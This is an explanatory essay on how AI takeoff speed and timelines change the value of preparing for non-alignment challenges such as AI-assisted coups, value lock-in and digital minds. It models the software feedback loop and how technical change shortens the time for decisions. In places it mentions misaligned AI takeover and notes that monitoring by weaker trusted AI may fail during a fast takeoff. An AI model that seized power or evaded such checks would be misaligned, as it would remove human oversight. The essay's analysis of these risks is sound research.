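# How takeoff speed and timelines change the value of preparing for AI challenges other than alignment

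## What takeoff speed, timelines and non-alignment challenges mean

Non-alignment challenges are problems that rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) would raise even if AI systems did what people wanted. For example, an obedient system can help a general stage a coup or design a pathogen for its user. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Researchers worry about it chiefly because misaligned systems might gain control over humanity's future, which they call AI takeover.

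People could start preparing for such problems today, or they could wait and let more capable AI systems do much of the work. The wiser choice depends largely on timelines and takeoff speed. Timelines are the length of time from today until full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the research and engineering that improves AI. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from there to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some people expect this to take months, and others expect it to take years.

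### Problems that remain if alignment succeeds

Six challenges recur in the literature. The examples here come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought.

- AI-assisted seizure of power: a dictator could staff the army and police with robots that follow every order, and would then no longer need the loyalty of soldiers who might refuse to put down an uprising.
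- Destructive technologies: one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.
- Damage to collective reasoning: once AI can write fluent, targeted arguments for false claims, anyone can put the equivalent of an army of lawyers and lobbyists behind a falsehood.
- Digital minds, meaning AI systems that may matter morally in their own right: a company could train its systems to deny that they are sentient, whatever the truth, because the denial is convenient.
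- Space resources: Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a country that claimed the resources beyond Earth first could come to dominate all the others without a war.
- Lock-in of values, where lock-in means that a decision or a distribution of power becomes very hard to reverse: a regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and go on replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

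MacAskill and Moorhouse add others, including competition that rewards the most reckless and challenges that nobody has yet imagined. They call all of these, together with AI takeover, "grand challenges". A development counts as one if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale from immediate painless extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together. This threshold is lower than existential catastrophe, so it would include a technology that might let a totalitarian regime hold one per cent of all resources forever.

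### Where the question came from

Many people who expect superintelligence have thought that effort spent on anything except alignment is wasted. They reason that if alignment fails, AI will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if it succeeds, people can ask the aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view, and cite earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes as sources for it.

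In January 2024, the researcher Lukas Finnveden released the lists collected in Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well*, an early attempt to set out what work on challenges other than alignment might involve. He described the projects as "not primarily" about aligning or controlling AI, and thought most of them would be worth doing even if AI were guaranteed to be aligned. One list deals with governing very rapid growth, another with public reasoning, and another with the sentience and rights of digital minds. The last covers both backup plans in case alignment fails and ways for AI systems to cooperate. Finnveden said that few of the ideas were his own, and that the projects would be especially valuable if transformative AI were about ten years away or less.

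In a March 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse disputed the second half of the all-or-nothing argument, the claim that aligned AI will solve the other problems. They accept that deferral, which means leaving a problem until later AI systems can help to solve it, is often sensible. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, extra searching by hand today helps only until the better method arrives. But deferral requires usable AI labour, meaning AI work that is capable, trusted and widely adopted enough to help people with a given problem before its deadline. It must also allow for lead time, the gap between starting an action and its taking effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that several challenges will arrive, or the last good chance to prevent them will pass, before AI can help.

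### Speed and date as separate quantities

People who agree on the year in which AI will automate its own research can still disagree about how fast the world will change afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that this explains much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. She compares three views of a world in which AI automates science on the same date. On the fast view, AI improves AI so quickly that it becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Inventions that would have taken humans centuries then arrive in quick succession. On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but the process needs robots and factories as well as software, so the world takes some years to become unrecognisable. Many sceptics expect no takeoff and think AI will only speed research up somewhat, or keep it from stalling.

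Leaving the sceptics aside, speed and date give four combinations. "Soon" here means within a few years, and "late" a decade or more away.

| | Fast takeoff (months) | Slow takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** | Takeoff starts in a world much like today's, where few organisations outside the software industry rely heavily on AI and no binding international agreement covers it. Superintelligence follows within months, so most protections have to be in place beforehand. | Takeoff starts in the same unprepared world but lasts for years. Governments learn as they go, with steadily better AI systems to advise them, though they begin with little practice in using any. |
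| **Late** | Companies and ministries have worked with AI for a decade or more, and researchers have had the same decade to study the problems. Once takeoff starts, events move in months, and institutions fall back on whatever they built earlier. | People get a long run-up and then a transition that lasts for years. They can see many problems coming and put AI systems to work on them, which leaves less that only early effort could have achieved. |

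Takeoff speed and date may be correlated, which would make some of the four cells more likely than others. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a later takeoff to be slower. First, several feedback loops could drive AI progress, and the quickest will probably close first. That loop produces a software-driven takeoff, in which AI improves algorithms on existing chips without waiting for new factories. Loops that run through chip design and production take longer. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to find, both the wait for takeoff and the takeoff itself will be longer.

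OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses the same two-by-two grid but pairs timelines and takeoff speeds the opposite way. Many people at the company thought short timelines made a slow takeoff more likely, because delay lets unused computing power build up, and a later advance could exploit it all at once. They also thought short timelines with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations.

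These positions are compatible because they address different questions. Forethought compares worlds in which AI research turns out easy with worlds in which it turns out hard, which is the comparison someone needs when dividing effort between scenarios. OpenAI asked what happens in a single world if developers hold back, which anyone deciding whether to slow AI development has to consider.

### Why the clock starts at automated AI research

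The meaning of "slow" takeoff has changed a lot. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measured takeoff from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across the board, to superintelligence. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a slow takeoff on his scale lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Today's debate is over whether takeoff will last months or years, both of which are moderate on Bostrom's scale.

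Later writers wanted a measurable definition, and many used economic growth. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year. A one-year doubling means 100 per cent, which Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) on governance, puts at about thirty times the present rate. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be unprecedented in economic history. Tom Davidson's measure, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is based on what AI can do. It is the time between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

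Economic output is a poor guide to when to prepare, for two reasons. The first is that it can hide steady progress in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. The AI part can improve steadily for years while it is too small to show up in total output, and then dominate the total. That takeoff is gradual, but it can count as fast on Christiano's measure. The second reason matters more here. A group could use AI to take over a government well before the growth figures changed, so preparation that waited for them to change would start too late.

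Starting from AGI has a different drawback, because people mean different things by the term. Cotra notes that forecasters with the very shortest timelines tend to have a milder kind of AGI in mind. They therefore date the start of takeoff earlier, which makes it look longer than it is. Full automation of AI research is a narrower event, and it is the moment that matters for speed because AI progress then no longer has to wait for human researchers.

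This choice has drawbacks. Companies automate research gradually, so progress will speed up before the official start. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people agree on an earlier alarm, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when a company has reached the mark. Cotra prefers to track physical technology, counting how many years of progress at the old human pace happen in each calendar year. This is probably the better guide to how takeoff will feel to people who don't work at an AI company, but it responds too late to show when preparation has to be finished, for the same reason that output does.

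### The value of preparing now as a product

Take one scenario, such as an early and fast takeoff. The value of preparing for it now is the product of three numbers:

*chance of the scenario × chance of avoiding AI takeover in it × gain from acting early*

The gain from acting early is how much more the same work achieves if done now rather than later. The total value of the work is the sum of the products for all the scenarios.

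The formula adapts one in Forethought's note, which defines trajectory impact as the gain from making futures without an AI takeover better, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Trajectory impact is one kind of leverage, the good that an effort would do if a particular scenario came about, regardless of how likely that scenario is. Forethought counts the whole improvement that the effort brings. A decision about timing needs a stricter measure, which compares the effort with the same effort made later, as the drug example shows. Searching for drugs by hand does some good, but if AI will soon search far better, most of that good would have come anyway, and the gain from acting early is small. The gain can even be negative if people would have spent the same money more wisely after learning more.

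Suppose, for illustration, that a scenario has a 20 per cent chance of happening, people in it have a 60 per cent chance of avoiding takeover, and acting early would improve the resulting future by 2 per cent. Multiplying these gives 0.24 per cent. If the corresponding figures for a second scenario are 50 per cent, 80 per cent and half a per cent, the product is 0.20 per cent. The first scenario therefore deserves slightly more of the effort, even though it is less likely and more dangerous.

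In these terms, the all-or-nothing view sets the gain from acting early at zero, because aligned superintelligence would do the work anyway if people avoid takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute that zero. The formula still implies the view's other claim, that a low chance of avoiding takeover reduces the value of all the remaining work.

Takeoff speed and date affect all three numbers. The chance of a scenario is a judgement about how likely a particular combination of speed and date is. Forethought argues that a fast takeoff lowers the chance of avoiding AI takeover, because the most workable safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones, and the weaker systems can't keep up with a sudden jump in ability. A later date probably raises that chance, because it leaves more time for research on alignment and security. But a later date could also lower it, because current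 systems learn a good deal about human values from human writing, and later developers may build AI by some other method.

The gain from acting early is harder to predict. A fast takeoff leaves little time for later effort, which makes an early start more valuable. But if takeoff is also close, a project with a long lead time may not take effect before it is needed, in which case starting now gains nothing. If takeoff is distant, slow projects have time to mature, but other people also have time to do the same work without any early push. A fast takeoff can therefore make takeover harder to avoid and early work more useful. If it halves the chance of avoiding takeover, the gain from acting early has to double for the work to keep its value.

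The formula also simplifies by assuming that work on non-alignment challenges does not affect the risk of takeover, though Forethought admits that many projects affect both. It is unclear whether legal rights for digital minds would raise or lower that risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such rights might give AI systems less reason to seize power, or might give them a stronger position from which to try. The formula also leaves out anything that improves a future in which takeover does happen, which is the purpose of Finnveden's backup plans.

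## Why a software-driven takeoff could be fast

AI progress can lead to further AI progress through three feedback loops. AI systems can find better algorithms, which get more out of the chips a company already has. They can design better chips. They can also help build more chip factories, either by running the machines or by earning the money that pays for them. In each loop, the resulting better AI does the research for the next round.

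The loops differ most in how long one round takes. Researchers can test a new prompt or a small change to a model within days. The slowest step in the software loop is training a leading model from scratch, which takes several months. A new generation of chips usually takes a year or more to design, and then a factory has to make it. Building and equipping a new factory takes several years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the software loop partly because the loops that run through the wider economy will be slower.

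The software loop also needs the fewest people. Only thousands of researchers work on the most advanced AI, according to GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, and nearly all of their work happens on computers. A company that automated those jobs would close the loop. To close the other two loops, AI would also have to replace chip engineers, factory technicians, builders and the people who supply them.

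Outsiders would find this loop the hardest to see. They can photograph a factory or trace a new chip through orders and deliveries, but a better training method can stay on servers the company already runs. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that most proposals for governing AI rely on counting chips or limiting the computing power used in training. Fast software progress would soon make those measures outdated.

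### A model of the software loop

Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do more research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling is quicker. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and the process slows down.

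The general version uses one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done by humans and AIs so far) doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or when some other improvement is equally useful.

By this definition, software grows in proportion to cumulative research raised to the power *r*. To double software once, cumulative research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software also doubles the workforce. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the time:

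*time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)*

If *r* is 1.2, the ratio is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last. An endless series of doublings would then take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 9 times as long as the first. If the first takes a month, the whole series takes about nine months. If *r* is 2, the ratio is about 0.71 and the series takes only 3.4 times as long as the first doubling. An endless number of doublings in a few months is impossible, so something outside the formula has to stop the process.

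If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress can still be fast at first. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer, so a first doubling of 30 days is followed by doublings of 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson note that this is still roughly a thirtyfold improvement in under a year. They think that is perhaps similar to the present yearly rate, which includes gains from new hardware, and it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

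The simple formula generously assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. A second paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, drops this assumption because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort, wait for one another and share the same chips for their experiments. The paper therefore raises the simple ratio to a power *p*, with a central value of 0.3. The table shows the effect with *r* held constant.

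| *r* | Simple model: each doubling compared with the last | Simple model: all doublings compared with the first | *p* = 0.3: each doubling compared with the last | *p* = 0.3: all doublings compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | no limit | 1.09 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9 | 0.97 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 | 0.90 | 10 |

Progress still switches between speeding up and slowing down at *r* = 1, but both changes are more gradual. At *r* = 1.2, the pace hardly changes from one doubling to the next. The speed of takeoff then depends mainly on the size of the initial jump in research speed when AI takes over the research.

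### Limits to efficiency and training time

Better algorithms can only get so much out of fixed hardware, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Forethought estimates the distance to that limit, starting from a rough comparison with people. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, while the first AI able to automate AI research might take 10^28 to train. Matching human efficiency would then be a ten-thousandfold gain. Better teaching material and better learning algorithms than the brain's might add a good deal more. The paper estimates a total gain of 6 to 16 factors of ten, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

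This is the least supported estimate in the paper, as Davidson and Houlden more or less admit. Nobody has measured how far a learning system could surpass the brain, and the largest gain they cite from past data is about a hundredfold over three years. The estimate matters because they assume that *r* falls steadily as software approaches the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance, and progress slows from then on.

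Training time is another constraint, because researchers can't produce a new generation of AI every week if each one takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. When Forethought included this tradeoff in its simulations, the results barely changed. That seems right for a process that accelerates gently. It would be less reassuring if *r* were 2 or 3, because training times would then have to shrink very quickly.

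### Estimates of r and of the jump in AI progress

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing past growth in research effort with past growth in software efficiency. The best data come from image recognition, where the research institute Epoch AI found an *r* of about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson estimate that *r* for AI software is now about 1 to 4, after allowing for gains that these figures miss. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a takeoff in which the number of chips stays fixed.

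Forethought goes through the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, for which nobody has yet looked for algorithms | 1.7 |
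| By 2030, many of the easier improvements have gone | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a direct measurement of *r*, and it comes from a different kind of AI. The rest are multipliers based on little evidence, and lowering the final estimate by a sixth would bring it down to 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore give a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after the first jump.

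The estimate of that jump assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each one thinks 30 times as fast. This gives 900 times as much thinking but a far smaller speed-up, because extra researchers soon get in one another's way and the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. A simple economic calculation puts the speed-up at a factor of 15, while answers from five AI researchers in a survey imply a factor of about 10 for software. The paper uses a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. By its measure, software has recently doubled about every three months, so the median implies that the first doubling would take about 11 days.

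The simulations combine these ranges, and the paper reports the following chances.

| AI progress, at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, to the first version of ChatGPT. If AI that already matched the best human AI researchers improved by the same amount, it would probably far surpass people in many fields. On this forecast, a takeoff of about a year is more likely than not, but one of a few weeks would require several of the parameters to have unlikely values.

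The simulation holds the number of chips constant, but companies would almost certainly keep buying more, so real progress could be faster than forecast. It also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether a new system is safe or legal, and such checks would slow progress.

### The case that computing power would hold it back

Critics of these forecasts think AI research depends more on experiments than on ideas. Suppose a company's chips can run a hundred large experiments a week. Even with a million AI researchers, it could still run only a hundred. The researchers would choose better experiments and waste fewer, but they would still have to wait for the results.

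The disagreement is about how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Forethought assumes that more thinking always helps, with diminishing returns. If thinking instead needs a roughly proportional amount of experimentation to be useful, extra thinking alone soon gains nothing, and the takeoff fizzles out whatever *r* was in the past. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this by looking at how AI companies divide their budgets between staff and computing power when the relative prices change. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe those findings as inconclusive.

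Some algorithms also help only with large amounts of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and co-workers, who found that past algorithmic progress was much larger at the scale of leading models than at small scale. In the extreme case, the available computing power limits what better algorithms can achieve, and once AI reaches that limit, it stops improving until someone installs more chips. Historical estimates of *r* would then be misleading, because they come from years in which computing power grew enormously.

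Eth and Davidson list several ways around the limit that computing power puts on experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. And AI researchers could concentrate on prompting, fine-tuning and the tools around a model, all of which need little computing power.

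The last suggestion has a drawback. In Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), AI systems do well at this sort of work because they can try many ideas with few resources. They have more trouble improving the main training run, since it takes so long to learn whether a change has worked at full scale. If two parts of a system each use half of its computing power, and AI nearly eliminates what one part needs but can't improve the other, total efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until the other part catches up.

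They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might become extremely good at optimising code and other work that a computer can check, and keep improving its own algorithms, while progressing much more slowly in law or medicine. The software loop would then be running fast without having produced superintelligence. This possibility weakens the inference that faster AI research means takeoff will take months, although a narrow system could also discover a method that improves AI's other abilities.

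These points make the optimistic parts of the simulations harder to rely on, but they don't show that limited computing power must prevent a fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden mention sceptics who doubt that the process would last beyond a single tenfold gain in efficiency, and the data so far can't rule out that the sceptics are right.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

AI now does a noticeable share of AI research. According to GovAI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026, with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days.

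Such a share measures how much work people delegate, not how much faster they progress. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and nothing else changed, the company would finish 1.35 times as fast. Its speed would double only if half the work took no time. This calculation leaves out the help that AI gives people with the remaining work and the time they spend supervising the AI.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work vary widely. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these figures, think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the amount of code the company's engineers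 merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic says it does not yet have AI that can develop its own successor unaided.

Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

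*algorithmic progress per unit of research effort × extra research effort per unit of AI ability × extra AI ability per unit of algorithmic progress*

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1. They set the first, which resembles *r*, at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and this makes the third quantity about 6.5. The second therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent or so.

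Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. If AI gave researchers no advantage then and gives them a fourfold advantage now, the advantage grew by about 9 per cent a point. At the threshold of 15 per cent a point, it would have grown more than ninefold. Even fourfold is probably too high, so the loop was below the threshold on average over this period.

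That is the best available evidence against the idea that takeoff has begun, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen next. The average covers more than a year of rapid change, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. More fundamentally, the calculation describes companies in which people still do much of the research. The model with *r* begins when AI does all of it, and every software gain then adds directly to the workforce. A loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold as companies automate the remaining tasks.

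Two of the co-authors took a similar view in a note for METR (2026). They described the calibration as a very loose first draft. They thought that none of the possible bottlenecks had overwhelming evidence behind it and that a long and rapid acceleration remained possible.

GovAI's September paper expresses more concern, arguing that the feedback could compress years of progress into months or less and overcome diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, all in a personal capacity. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they also acknowledge that hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns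 could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Pachocki and Clark presumably know more than outsiders about their companies' work, which gives their concern some weight. But the figures they cite in public come from those companies and don't establish how strong the feedback loop is.

### Whether early takeoffs would be faster

Forethought argues that early takeoffs are likely to be fast, partly because the software loop would close first. Eth and Davidson add another reason. Researchers use up the easier improvements over time, so the sooner AI takes over the research, the more of those improvements remain and the more likely *r* is to still be above 1.

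The estimate of 1.2 already corrects for this. Forethought lowers *r* by 0.17 for every tenfold gain in training efficiency, and assumes one such gain about every two years. If that continued, *r* would fall to 1 in about 2032. A takeoff that began after that would still start with a jump, but software progress would then slow down. The exact year means little because the starting value is so uncertain, but *r* would clearly fall over time as long as the limit to efficiency stays where it is.

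The growing supply of chips is an argument on the other side, because it could make a later takeoff faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's computing power for AI is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a takeoff five years later would begin with nearly 400 times as much. Growth will probably slow before then as electricity and money run short, but the later takeoff would still have far more hardware for running AI researchers and their experiments. That build-up is why people at OpenAI paired short timelines with slow takeoffs.

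In the past these two effects have roughly offset each other. Ideas became harder to find, but research inputs grew quickly, so algorithms kept improving at a fairly steady rate. Which effect would dominate in a takeoff depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on computing power, which is unsettled. If good thinking can replace most large experiments, starting early does little to slow takeoff, and the remaining easy improvements make it faster. If better algorithms require ever larger machines, the chips matter more, and an early takeoff would be slower. In that case, software alone would also be less likely to drive a fast takeoff at any date.

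## How fast technical change shortens the time for decisions

AI that can do all AI research could probably soon do research in other fields too. New weapons, medicines and means of surveillance might arrive much faster than they do today, while the people deciding how to respond would think no faster than before. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last hundred years happening in ten.

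"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the ideas, discoveries and technologies of the century from 1925 compressed into ten years. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb around 200 days later. (The real interval ran from December 1938 to July 1945, so a strict tenth would be nearer 240 days.) The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires break up, 30 new states write their constitutions in less than a year.

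The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasted thirteen days. In the compressed century, it would last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the American side had been forced to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

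MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that a faster century would be worse overall, and it might be safer in one respect. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that some dangers, such as possible nuclear war, last as long as a particular state of the world does. Faster progress could mean fewer years of exposure to them. Other dangers come with a transition, such as the invention of superintelligent AI, and people are safer from those when they have more time to prepare. The compressed century has more than one nuclear close call a year, but no more in total than the real century, and people have less time to handle each one.

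### What would not speed up

The harm from accelerating technology comes from whatever doesn't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, people who thought, argued and voted ten times as fast would experience 31 hours as thirteen days, and history would take the same course. But people can't absorb an unfamiliar idea in a tenth of the time. Elections take place on fixed dates, and governments negotiating a treaty have to consult their allies and their own parliaments. Institutions also learn by trial and error, which means waiting to see how a rule fails before fixing it.

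MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second thought experiment. In it, technology advances as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. People face the same number of developments but have less time to understand each one.

This version describes a takeoff better, because the first one speeds up human events that AI would not speed up. If only technology had accelerated, the missile crisis could still have lasted thirteen days, but those days would have contained 130 days' worth of technical change. Kennedy would have had to divide his attention among more new problems.

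Some inventions also shorten the time available for a single decision. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for a telephone call. The flight between Islamabad and Delhi takes five minutes. A takeoff could therefore crowd more decisions into each year and, where new weapons are faster, leave less time for some of them.

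Sandberg compares slow control to steering a boat. A helmsman who reacts late keeps turning after the boat has swung round, then overcorrects, and the boat sways from side to side. Regulators can similarly write rules for products that companies have already replaced. Sandberg suggests that something similar contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new instruments that banks were trading.

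Some technologies would advance faster than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Slow institutions would also delay some inventions. A new drug would still need clinical trials and a regulator's approval, which would give society some time to adjust. But cyberattacks don't require approval, and a government can approve its own secret weapons program. Controls are therefore likely to lag furthest behind technologies whose makers don't need outside approval.

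### Duration multiplied by speed-up

How much changes while an institution is making up its mind depends on two numbers:

*technical change before a process finishes = duration of the process × speed-up*

The answer is measured in years of progress at the ordinary pace. A speed-up of 10 is the rate of the compressed century, and a speed-up of 3 is milder. A speed-up of 30, Finnveden's figure from Forethought's list of governance projects, would bring a hundred years of technology in just a few years.

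| Process | Duration | Change at 3 times normal speed | At 10 times | At 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice of a US vaccine advisory meeting | 15 days | 6 weeks | 5 months | 15 months |
| Illinois AI safety law, from first bill to signature | 5 months | 15 months | 4 years | 13 years |
| First round of a world constitutional convention | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Illinois AI safety law, from first bill to first audits | 23 months | 6 years | 19 years | 57 years |
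| Treaty | 2 years | 6 years | 20 years | 60 years |
| US presidential term | 4 years | 12 years | 40 years | 120 years |

Finnveden proposes the convention, in which about a thousand delegates, drawn from countries in proportion to their population, would meet once AI reached an agreed level of ability and decide how to proceed. He suggests a year for the first round. The two-year figure for treaties is the lowest that fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, since they say only that negotiations can take "years".

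If technology advanced at three times the normal speed, governments would struggle but could still operate in a recognisable way. At thirty times, a one-year convention would span as much change as the world saw between 1995 and 2025, and a four-year presidential term would span as much as it saw between 1905 and 2025. But progress might run into limits before the four years were over, so the largest figures in the table are better read as upper bounds.

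The table also assumes that each process begins after the acceleration does. Suppose negotiators start work on a treaty that takes two years to negotiate, and technical change speeds up tenfold after the first year and a half. By the time they finish, they will have seen 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 years' worth of change at the ordinary pace. If they had waited for the acceleration to start, they would have seen 20 years' worth.

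Governments could also try to limit the speed of change. Finnveden suggests that countries might agree never to let technology or the economy grow more than five times as fast as in 2023. A four-year presidential term would then bring at most 20 years' worth of change. Each country would need a way to verify that its rivals were slowing down too, which he describes as a big open problem.

### An AI law passed in 2026

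On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The first possible audit therefore comes almost 18 months after the signing.

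AI will change a good deal in that time even without a takeoff. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete on half of its attempts, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the length would double 4.5 times in eighteen months, an increase of about 23-fold. If the best models could do one-hour tasks on the day the governor signed, their successors would be doing 23-hour tasks when the audits began. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The increase would be eightfold if the doubling time were six months, and 64-fold if it were three.

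A 23-fold increase in task length does not mean AI is 23 times as dangerous or useful. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success, and a model that fails half the time may be useless for work that has to be right. The measure leaves out how widely people use AI and how fast other technologies advance, so it can't be used as the speed-up in the formula above. The calculation also assumes that a recent trend will continue for another year and a half.

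The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* may keep up with technical change in some respects, because each large developer writes its own safety framework and must review it at least once a year, so the details can change without a new law. An auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework and the Act's other requirements for safety frameworks and transparency. But the Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that better algorithms could make outdated. The state's emergency management agency has until January 2029, two and a half years after the Act was signed, to publish its first report, which can recommend changes to the Act. If technical change were ten times faster than normal, 25 years' worth would happen by that deadline, which is the first scheduled chance to correct a mistake.

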